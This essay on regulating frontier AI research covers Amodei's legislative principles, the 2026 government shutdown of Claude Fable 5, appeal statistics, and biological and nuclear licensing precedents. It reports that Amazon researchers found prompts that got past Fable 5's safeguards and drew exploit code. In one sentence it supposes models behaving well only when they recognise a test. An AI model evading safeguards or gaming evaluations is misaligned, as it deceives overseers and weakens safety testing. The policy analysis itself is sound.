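Anthropic's June framework lists automated AI research as one of four catastrophic risks, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the power it describes is to block deployment. Amodei asked for broader powers on 30 November, when he set out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block either step, or a commercial release, under a "well-defined administrative process". Amodei also repeated his September call for compulsory embedded evaluators.

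Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period, and that Anthropic's version exempts safety research.

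The wait would give people time to study a new model before researchers use it to develop the next one. But it would slow progress by less than its length implies. If a lab produces a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would not stretch the cycle to seven months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

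An authority would also have trouble enforcing the limit from outside, because the work happens on the company's own computers. Inspectors would need usage records and would have to judge borderline cases, such as a tool that makes training both faster and easier to monitor. Embedded evaluators could do much of this if they could see those records and report a breach to the authority without the company's approval.

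Amodei's fifth principle would pace the industry by requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. This goes further than product testing because it governs when a company may develop an ability, even one it never plans to sell. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in these terms, as control over when AIs above a given level are developed in a country.

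Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that approving models one by one can work. They argue that scientists do not know how to establish reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, so official approval could make reckless development look respectable. This is a serious objection to a regime that presumes a model is safe until tests prove otherwise, but a weaker one to a regime that can refuse permission because a model's dangers are unknown.

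The paperwork could also become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and worries that companies could produce one risk assessment for the law and another for real use. An authority could reduce this risk by demanding the documents that managers used in making decisions.

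Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says one of his top priorities will be getting as much of the new plan as possible passed. Congress could test that promise by putting his five principles into a bill.

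Even the November plan mostly regulates models and training runs. It does not go as far as the rules in biology, which require permission for some individual experiments, or public ownership, which would let the state choose the research.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government shut down two of Anthropic's models, although it had no AI licensing law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems.

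At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

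Lutnick used the rules that restrict exports of sensitive technology. They allow the Commerce Department to send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries. The letter also cited a provision of a 2018 export-control law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

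These rules probably did not cover the use of a chatbot. A user receives answers but not the model's weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government might reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

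The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to invent a problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

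Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same material, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, celebrated the order. A fair procedure would have required officials to explain why they treated Fable 5 differently, although these facts do not prove that they acted out of hostility.

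The government lifted its controls in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

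Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with official testers and a large allocation of computing power. Officials had gained much of what a licensing authority would want, but by negotiating with one company. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the federal review of new models as nominally voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same period.

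A real emergency could justify switching off a model within hours, but the order had more serious faults than its speed. Lutnick's letter did not mention the Amazon research or say what Anthropic had to do to get the model back. If CAISI had first compared Fable 5 with other public models, it could have settled the central factual dispute in days. The order was also poorly targeted as a control on research, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, including people who might have helped repair the safeguards, but let American employees use the same models to build more powerful ones.

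### False alarms and appeals

Even a careful authority would block safe models. To take invented figures, suppose that 2 of every 100 models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, the authority will block:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 dangerous models
- 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 safe models

It blocks 6.7 models in all, of which 1.8, or about 27%, are dangerous. Nearly three-quarters of the blocked models are safe, even though the test is right about 95% of the time, because there are 49 times as many safe models as dangerous ones. At that ratio, a small error rate among the safe models produces more alarms than the dangerous models do.

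A high rate of successful appeals would therefore not show that the authority was incompetent or biased, and it would not be a reason to abolish the test. Without the test, ten dangerous models in every 500 would reach the public instead of one.

An appeal needs new evidence, because running the same test again would probably repeat the same mistake, much as Goldman's second expert adds nothing by repeating the first. Suppose the appeal panel orders a different test that is equally accurate and makes independent errors. The second test would clear about 4.7 of the 4.9 safe models that the first test blocked, and 87% of the models still blocked would be dangerous. But it would also clear 0.18 of the 1.8 dangerous models that the first test blocked. The first test had already missed 0.2, so 0.38 dangerous models in every 100 would now get through, almost twice as many as before.

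The panel should be more cautious when the possible harm is greater. If the worst outcome is that a model helps with ordinary fraud, one good second test may be enough for release. If the model might help someone cause a pandemic, the panel could demand a third test or allow only vetted users in the meantime. The block should stay in force during the appeal, but the appeal should have a deadline as short as the FAA's, because a company with a safe model loses customers every week the block lasts.

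Developers will not appeal when a dangerous model passes, so an independent evaluator or a public advocate would need the right to challenge an approval. The figures would change as models improved. If 20 of every 100 models were dangerous, about 82% of the blocked models would be dangerous, and the authority could reasonably give its first test more weight. But if models learned to behave well only when they recognised a test, the 90% detection rate would fall and a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety.

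### Overruling a national authority

Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of an American licensing authority as easily as a cabinet secretary. The president could then block a critic's model or approve a supporter's without formally changing the rules.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The complaint is somewhat unfair, since Amodei asked in June for protection against political favouritism and in November for a defined procedure. But a procedure helps only if someone outside the authority can enforce it. Congress could write the danger thresholds into law, require the authority to publish its decisions with the evidence attached, and create an appeal panel whose members are not chosen by the president alone. Courts could check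 whether the authority had followed its own rules, though most judges would have to rely on experts for the science.

The European Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can question its members and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but cannot remove a single commissioner over one model. Parliament is unlikely to dismiss the Commission over a mistaken technical decision, so lawsuits from companies may put more pressure on the Commission in practice.

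### An authority above the state

A national authority cannot stop a foreign lab from doing the research it forbids at home. This gives governments a reason to hesitate and is the usual argument for an international body. Sam Altman has proposed a forum led by the United States, and scientists called for international oversight in an open letter in October 2026. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

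These ideas involve very different amounts of power. A hotline only passes on information. A US-led forum could agree on common tests and share warnings, but its members would have to enforce any decision through their own laws. The forum would probably start quickly, because allies already cooperate on testing. But China has little reason to accept decisions from a group led by its main rival, and other governments would remember that Trump refused Britain's request for an exemption during the Fable 5 shutdown.

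A treaty could go further by capping the computing power used in training. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking advanced chips and how their owners use them. The cap would cover research that never became a product, though it would need regular revision as labs learned to do more with fewer chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most often cited precedent. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need a similar agency, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The IAEA has less power. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board of 35 governments can report a violation to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can then veto action, including the United States and China, where nearly all frontier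 labs are based. An AI agency that depended on the Council could therefore do little against either country.

The agency would answer to the governments that appointed its board and paid for it. Citizens could influence it only through their own government, and people in a country without a seat on the board would have hardly any influence. Member states could require the agency to publish reasons for its decisions and let national legislators question its director. They would also need to create a tribunal for appeals, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. Without a tribunal, a lab would have nowhere to take its case if the agency blocked a safe model, and nor would the victims if it approved a dangerous one.

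## How biology licenses research before it is done

The powers Amodei proposed would apply when a lab trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Biologists often need permission for work as small as a single project or experiment. The United States and Britain have decades of experience with such rules for gene splicing, human embryos and dangerous viruses.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

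In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the work at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

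By 1973 biologists had an enzyme that cut DNA from different organisms so that the pieces would stick together, forming what they called recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy put Paul Berg in charge. In July 1974 his group asked researchers worldwide to join a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or to other viral DNA.

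Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but scientists seem to have respected it. The field was small, most of its researchers depended on public grants, and they expected an international meeting to settle the matter within months.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, and they agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and low air pressure so that air leaked in rather than out. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria and viruses that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, so that an escape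 would probably do no harm. A few experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or grew more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. Standards would be strict at first, and scientists could relax them as they learned more.

The agenda was narrow. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. The final statement acknowledged that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but left them for later. Berg made the final decisions on the guest list, which consisted almost entirely of leading molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Nobody represented laboratory technicians, environmental groups or people who lived near the laboratories.

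Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. In fact, Congress, the courts and several city councils soon took up the question, and Fredrickson describes about five years of recriminations. The narrow agenda and guest list probably helped the scientists agree in under four days, but people Berg had not invited had little reason to accept the result.

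### NIH's guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, made up mostly of scientists, helped. The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding rather than a law. But an institution that accepts the money must follow them in all its recombinant DNA research, including projects that others fund, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains.

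Each institution needs a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Some low-risk experiments are exempt, and some can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval before they begin. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, also need approval from NIH itself.

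NIH substantially revised its guidelines in 1978 and then changed them about every three months, relaxing many of them as evidence of safety accumulated. In the same period, the government added more members from outside science to the advisory committee. The system's main strength is that NIH could change the rules in response to new evidence without a new act of Congress. Its main weakness is that Congress never extended the rules to private companies, though many submitted their work to NIH voluntarily.

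NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers biohazards generally, including natural pathogens and toxins. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, a single committee member could approve some kinds of low-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. NIH would still have to approve the first request to study one of the more dangerous pathogens at a lower level of containment. Institutions would have to post all accident reports online. Under the draft, committees would spend less time on routine work and more on experiments that could hurt someone.

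### The citizens' board in Cambridge

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months. The council also created a review board.

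The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists. He thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views, since the dispute had begun among them, and people were already worried about researchers policing their own work. Instead he appointed local residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. They could hire scientific consultants and request reports from the biosafety committees at Harvard and MIT.

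In January 1977 the board recommended letting research go ahead at the second-highest containment level, under NIH's rules and some extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. The city then passed an ordinance that covered companies as well as universities. According to the National Library of Medicine, it required safety training for laboratory workers and gave technicians a place on the biosafety committees. Technicians had no representative at Asilomar, though they would have been among the first to suffer from an accident.

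The board had to judge only whether research at one level of containment might endanger public health in one city, which was a manageable question. Its members had months to learn the science, and well-informed scientists were willing to argue both sides in public. The board only gave advice, so elected councillors still made the decision. A citizens' board on AI would find it harder to hear both sides, because much of the evidence belongs to the labs and outside critics often cannot see it.

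### Embryo research in Britain

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Three of its 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research. In 1984 the majority proposed letting scientists study an embryo for up to 14 days if they had a licence from a new authority with a lay chair.

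The primitive streak, a line of cells from which the body's layout develops, appears at about 14 days. After this an embryo can rarely split into twins, so some people regard it as the point when an individual begins to exist. Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". With a fixed limit, an inspector can check compliance without judging the moral status of an embryo.

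Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won its first main vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but ran out of time. In 1990, after several more years of public debate, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to use an embryo in research without a licence, whoever pays for the work. It also limited research on an embryo to its first 14 days, or to the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes earlier.

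Parliament set the limit itself because the disagreement was moral. The members of Warnock's committee would still have disagreed had they known more embryology, and a majority of appointed experts would have had no better claim to decide than the minority. Putting the limit in the Act also assured opponents that the regulator could not extend it a few days at a time. This is close to Tucker's rule that unelected officials should not make big choices about values.

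The Act left decisions on individual projects to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose members the health secretary appoints. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, embryo researchers or funders of embryo research. People from those groups must make up at least a third but less than half of the other members. The Authority therefore has specialists who can explain the science, but they cannot outvote everyone else.

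A researcher applies for a licence for a specific project. The Authority consults outside scientists and inspects the laboratory, and a research ethics committee must approve the project. A licensing committee then checks that the research serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease, and that it needs human embryos. A licence lasts at most three years. In 2016, the Authority allowed Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in embryos to study early development, on condition that an ethics committee approved the work before she began. Fewer than a hundred projects have a licence at any time, so a committee can examine each one closely.

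The limit caused few practical difficulties while nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. Scientists can now do so, and they destroy embryos on that day because the law requires it, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British research body, has pointed out. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended an extension to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want more work within the current limit first. But the Authority can only recommend a change. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the rule to inform any new legislation, and papers from the HFEA (2026) show that in July the Authority expected the Council's report that autumn.

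The British system has lasted because the law covers everyone, the limit is easy to check, and elected politicians made the most divisive choice. But the law adapts slowly. For example, scientists can now build models of embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and these fall outside the Act even though the most advanced ones resemble real embryos in many ways. The Authority has asked for powers over them, but for now researchers follow a voluntary code.

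### Pathogens and private laboratories

American rules on dangerous pathogens have changed much more often. In 2011 it emerged that two teams with NIH funding had done gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. They had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed about 60% of people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Supporters said the research showed which mutations to watch for, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that terrorists would copy the method.

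In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects, but only the Department of Health and Human Services set one up. By July 2025 NIH had referred just four projects for review, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth.

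Four referrals in seven years could mean that such research was rare or that the definition was too narrow. In one disputed experiment, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China used NIH money to put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied. Critics thought they should have applied, but others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change had not made it more transmissible. The dispute shows how much power belongs to whoever decides which projects need review, and it does not depend on how COVID-19 began, which remains unresolved.

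The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump blocked it the day before, after universities had prepared for it, and ordered a replacement within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September 2025 that the deadline had passed without one. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

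It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely has the potential for such an outcome can receive money after a single national body has reviewed it:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project might meet the definition.
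2. If it might, a committee at the institution, with at least five experts, helps to assess the risks and benefits and write a safety plan.
3. The national body makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said the rules did not apply to them.
4. If the work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

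The duty to stop is a sensible response to experiments with unpredictable results. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the definition depends heavily on judgement, and experts disagree about the benefits they are supposed to weigh. The eight specialists interviewed by the GAO split evenly on whether research of this kind had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Some infectious disease experts fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

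The 2026 policy largely does not bind private laboratories, which carry out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific cited by the Congressional Research Service. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards, and a footnote acknowledges that stopping dangerous research everywhere would take a new law. It also does not cover most purely computational work. A company could use an AI model to design a more dangerous virus without breaking the policy, but it could not use federal money to try to make the virus. The White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology, but the policy does not ban that use, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

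The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress wrote into law in 2002. Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on an official list must register, including private companies. In 2023 the program covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people. A list makes it easy to tell who must register, but it can miss new organisms. The 2026 policy defines its scope by outcomes, so it can cover new organisms but leaves more room for argument.

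US gain-of-function rules kept changing largely because they were executive policy, which each administration could rewrite. Researchers had to prepare for requirements that never took effect, then wait for new ones. Britain avoided this by putting the basic rules in an Act of Parliament.

### What would an AI lab need permission to do?

NIH can enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, but frontier labs get their money from investors and customers. Licensing AI research would therefore require a law that covers private work, like the British Act, the Cambridge ordinance or the select agent rules.

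Voluntary restraint would also be harder for AI labs than it was for biologists in 1974. Pollack could object to Berg's experiment because Mertz had described it at a workshop before anyone carried it out. Frontier labs hide their plans from rivals, so outsiders often learn of an experiment only when it is over, if at all. The biologists who joined the moratorium risked losing credit for a discovery, but few had a company to protect. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the key enzyme, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976, after Asilomar. An AI lab that paused on its own could lose customers and investors within months.

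Even with a good law, it is hard to decide what a licence should cover. An embryo project has a beginning, an end and a limited supply of material. At a frontier lab, researchers constantly make small changes to code and data, start new training runs from half-finished models, and let AI agents run experiments for them. Suppose 1,000 researchers each started five experiments a day. Reviewing each experiment for one hour would take 625 people working eight-hour days. If simple rules sent only one experiment in 1,000 to a committee, a small staff could handle the five daily cases. But safety would then depend on those rules and on how researchers described their work, which they would have good reason to call routine.

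Large training runs are the easiest kind of AI research to count. But a limit on computing power resembles Asilomar's 10-litre limit on some cultures, which was simple to measure but only loosely related to danger. A small experiment can reveal a method that makes every later run more efficient, and a lab can add dangerous abilities to an existing model with much less computing power than was used to train it.

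An authority could instead license research programmes, as the HFEA does. A lab that wanted to use AI agents to develop new training methods, for example, would state its purpose, the most computing power it would use, its safeguards and the results that would make it stop. Reviewers would have trouble judging research that is both dangerous and useful. Safety researchers, for instance, sometimes train a model to deceive people to test methods of detecting deception. A ban based on outcomes, like the one for pathogens, could stop this work along with reckless experiments. Asilomar's approach would be better here because it allowed most risky work under stricter containment.

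Programmes also change as results come in, so a licence would need a duty to stop and report like the one in the 2026 pathogen policy. The trigger should be something staff can measure, such as a score on a test that the authority has chosen. Otherwise the people who most wanted to continue would decide whether a result was dangerous enough to report.

The most useful idea from biology may be NIH's rule that a laboratory needs permission to lower its containment. AI research is continuous, but lowering containment takes a distinct step, such as connecting a model to the internet, letting it start training runs without human approval, or switching off a system that monitors it. Each step can leave a record that an inspector can check. Under a similar rule for AI, routine experiments within existing containment could continue without a separate application.

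A permission rule would not catch a connection that an engineer opened by mistake, so the lab would also have to test its barriers. Berg and colleagues similarly told researchers in 1975 to rigorously test bacteria weakened to keep them from surviving outside the lab before relying on them. AI has no dependable equivalent of those bacteria, because a stolen copy of a model runs just as well on someone else's chips. An authority could therefore borrow from the select agent rules and require labs to register their most capable models and everyone with access to the weights.

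Congress could still set one firm limit itself, as Parliament did with the 14-day limit on embryo research. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would require somebody to decide first that a model is "significantly more capable" than the last. A clearer rule would forbid AI agents to start any training run above a fixed amount of computing power unless a named person had approved it. That limit would become outdated sooner than Britain's because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, while embryos develop at the same speed as they did in 1990. Congress would have to vote on the limit every year or two, or let the authority tighten it but not relax it.

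## State laboratories, joint laboratories and nationalisation

Unlike a licensing authority, a government that owns a laboratory can choose what the laboratory researches, as governments have long done with nuclear weapons. In 2026 both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies, though owning shares in a company is very different from directing its research.

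### From grants to nationalisation

| Arrangement | Example | Who sets the research agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | NIH grants to universities | Researchers propose projects and the funder chooses among them |
| Public laboratory | The US Naval Research Laboratory | Officials, who employ the scientists |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | Los Alamos | The government sets the goals and budget, and the contractor's scientists work out how to meet them |
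| Shareholding or golden share | Intel, U.S. Steel | Management, unless the shares carry enough votes or a veto |
| Command over a private firm | Orders under the Defense Production Act | Management, except for what the government orders or forbids |
| Full nationalisation | France's takeover of large industrial groups in 1982 | Ministers, or managers they appoint |

The contractor arrangement dates from the Second World War. According to the National Academies, the US government built large nuclear facilities, but contractors employed the people who worked there. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories still work this way. A government could do the same with AI by building data centres and hiring a company such as Anthropic to run them. The government would own the models and choose the goals without putting researchers on the civil service pay scale. But the contractor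 would know far more about the work than the officials supervising it.

A shareholding may give a government very little control. In 2025 the United States paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A golden share costs little but carries special rights, usually a veto over certain decisions. The Trump administration's golden share in U.S. Steel lets the president stop the company from closing some plants or moving its headquarters. A golden share in an AI lab could carry a veto over training runs, which would give the government much more control than a tenth of the ordinary stock.

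A government can also command a company without owning any of it. Anthropic's 2024 contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, tried to renegotiate, but Anthropic would not give up those two limits. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms such as China's Huawei, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Michael complained in March 2026 that the department had become "dependent on this one provider", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Anthropic sued. The government tried to control how the military could use Claude but left research decisions to Anthropic.

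In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as early forms of nationalisation, and concludes that AI is already being nationalised. This definition is too broad. India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public computing power, but Sarvam's managers would still decide what to build with it.

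### The 1946 plan for an atomic authority

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US State Department asked a group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group. Its most influential member was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They published their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in March 1946.

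The consultants did not think a treaty banning the bomb would give enough security, even with international inspectors. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would do all the intrinsically dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries, universities and companies could do the rest, with a licence where necessary.

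The consultants had practical reasons for preferring ownership to inspection. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out whether a country really intends to use its uranium for peaceful purposes. The consultants also doubted that a pure police force could attract good scientists or keep up with the technology. Researchers who visited a reactor to help its operators would notice more than ordinary inspectors. The Authority would also study explosives itself, so that it would be the first to know if a new discovery made a supposedly safe activity dangerous.

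A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The consultants knew that a country might seize the plants on its territory, so they wanted to spread the plants among countries to prevent any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. They estimated that a country would need at least a year after a seizure to build enough weapons to affect a war, which would give other countries time to respond.

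The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946 and added penalties that no country could veto. Under this plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it blocked the plan.

An AI version of the plan would reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory and ban them everywhere else. The concentrated supply chain for AI chips would help. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). But a large data centre is much less suspicious than an unauthorised uranium mine, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to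 find out what the chips were doing, which is the kind of problem the consultants hoped to avoid. A government that seized a finished model could also use it immediately, so other countries would not have a year's warning.

The consultants also made a scientific mistake in expecting the Authority to "denature" plutonium so that countries could use it in power reactors but not easily in bombs. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium. If Oppenheimer's group could misjudge the line between safe and dangerous work, an AI authority could too, so its founders should make that line easy to revise.

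### The Atomic Energy Commission and the hydrogen bomb

While diplomats argued at the UN, Congress created a national body, the Atomic Energy Commission, to take over the bomb programme from the army. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The president appointed the commission's five civilian members with the Senate's consent. They controlled nearly all the country's bomb material, production plants and nuclear laboratories, and the FBI had to investigate anyone who was to work with their secrets. A General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised them.

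After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that the weapon could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more. The commissioners asked the committee for advice.

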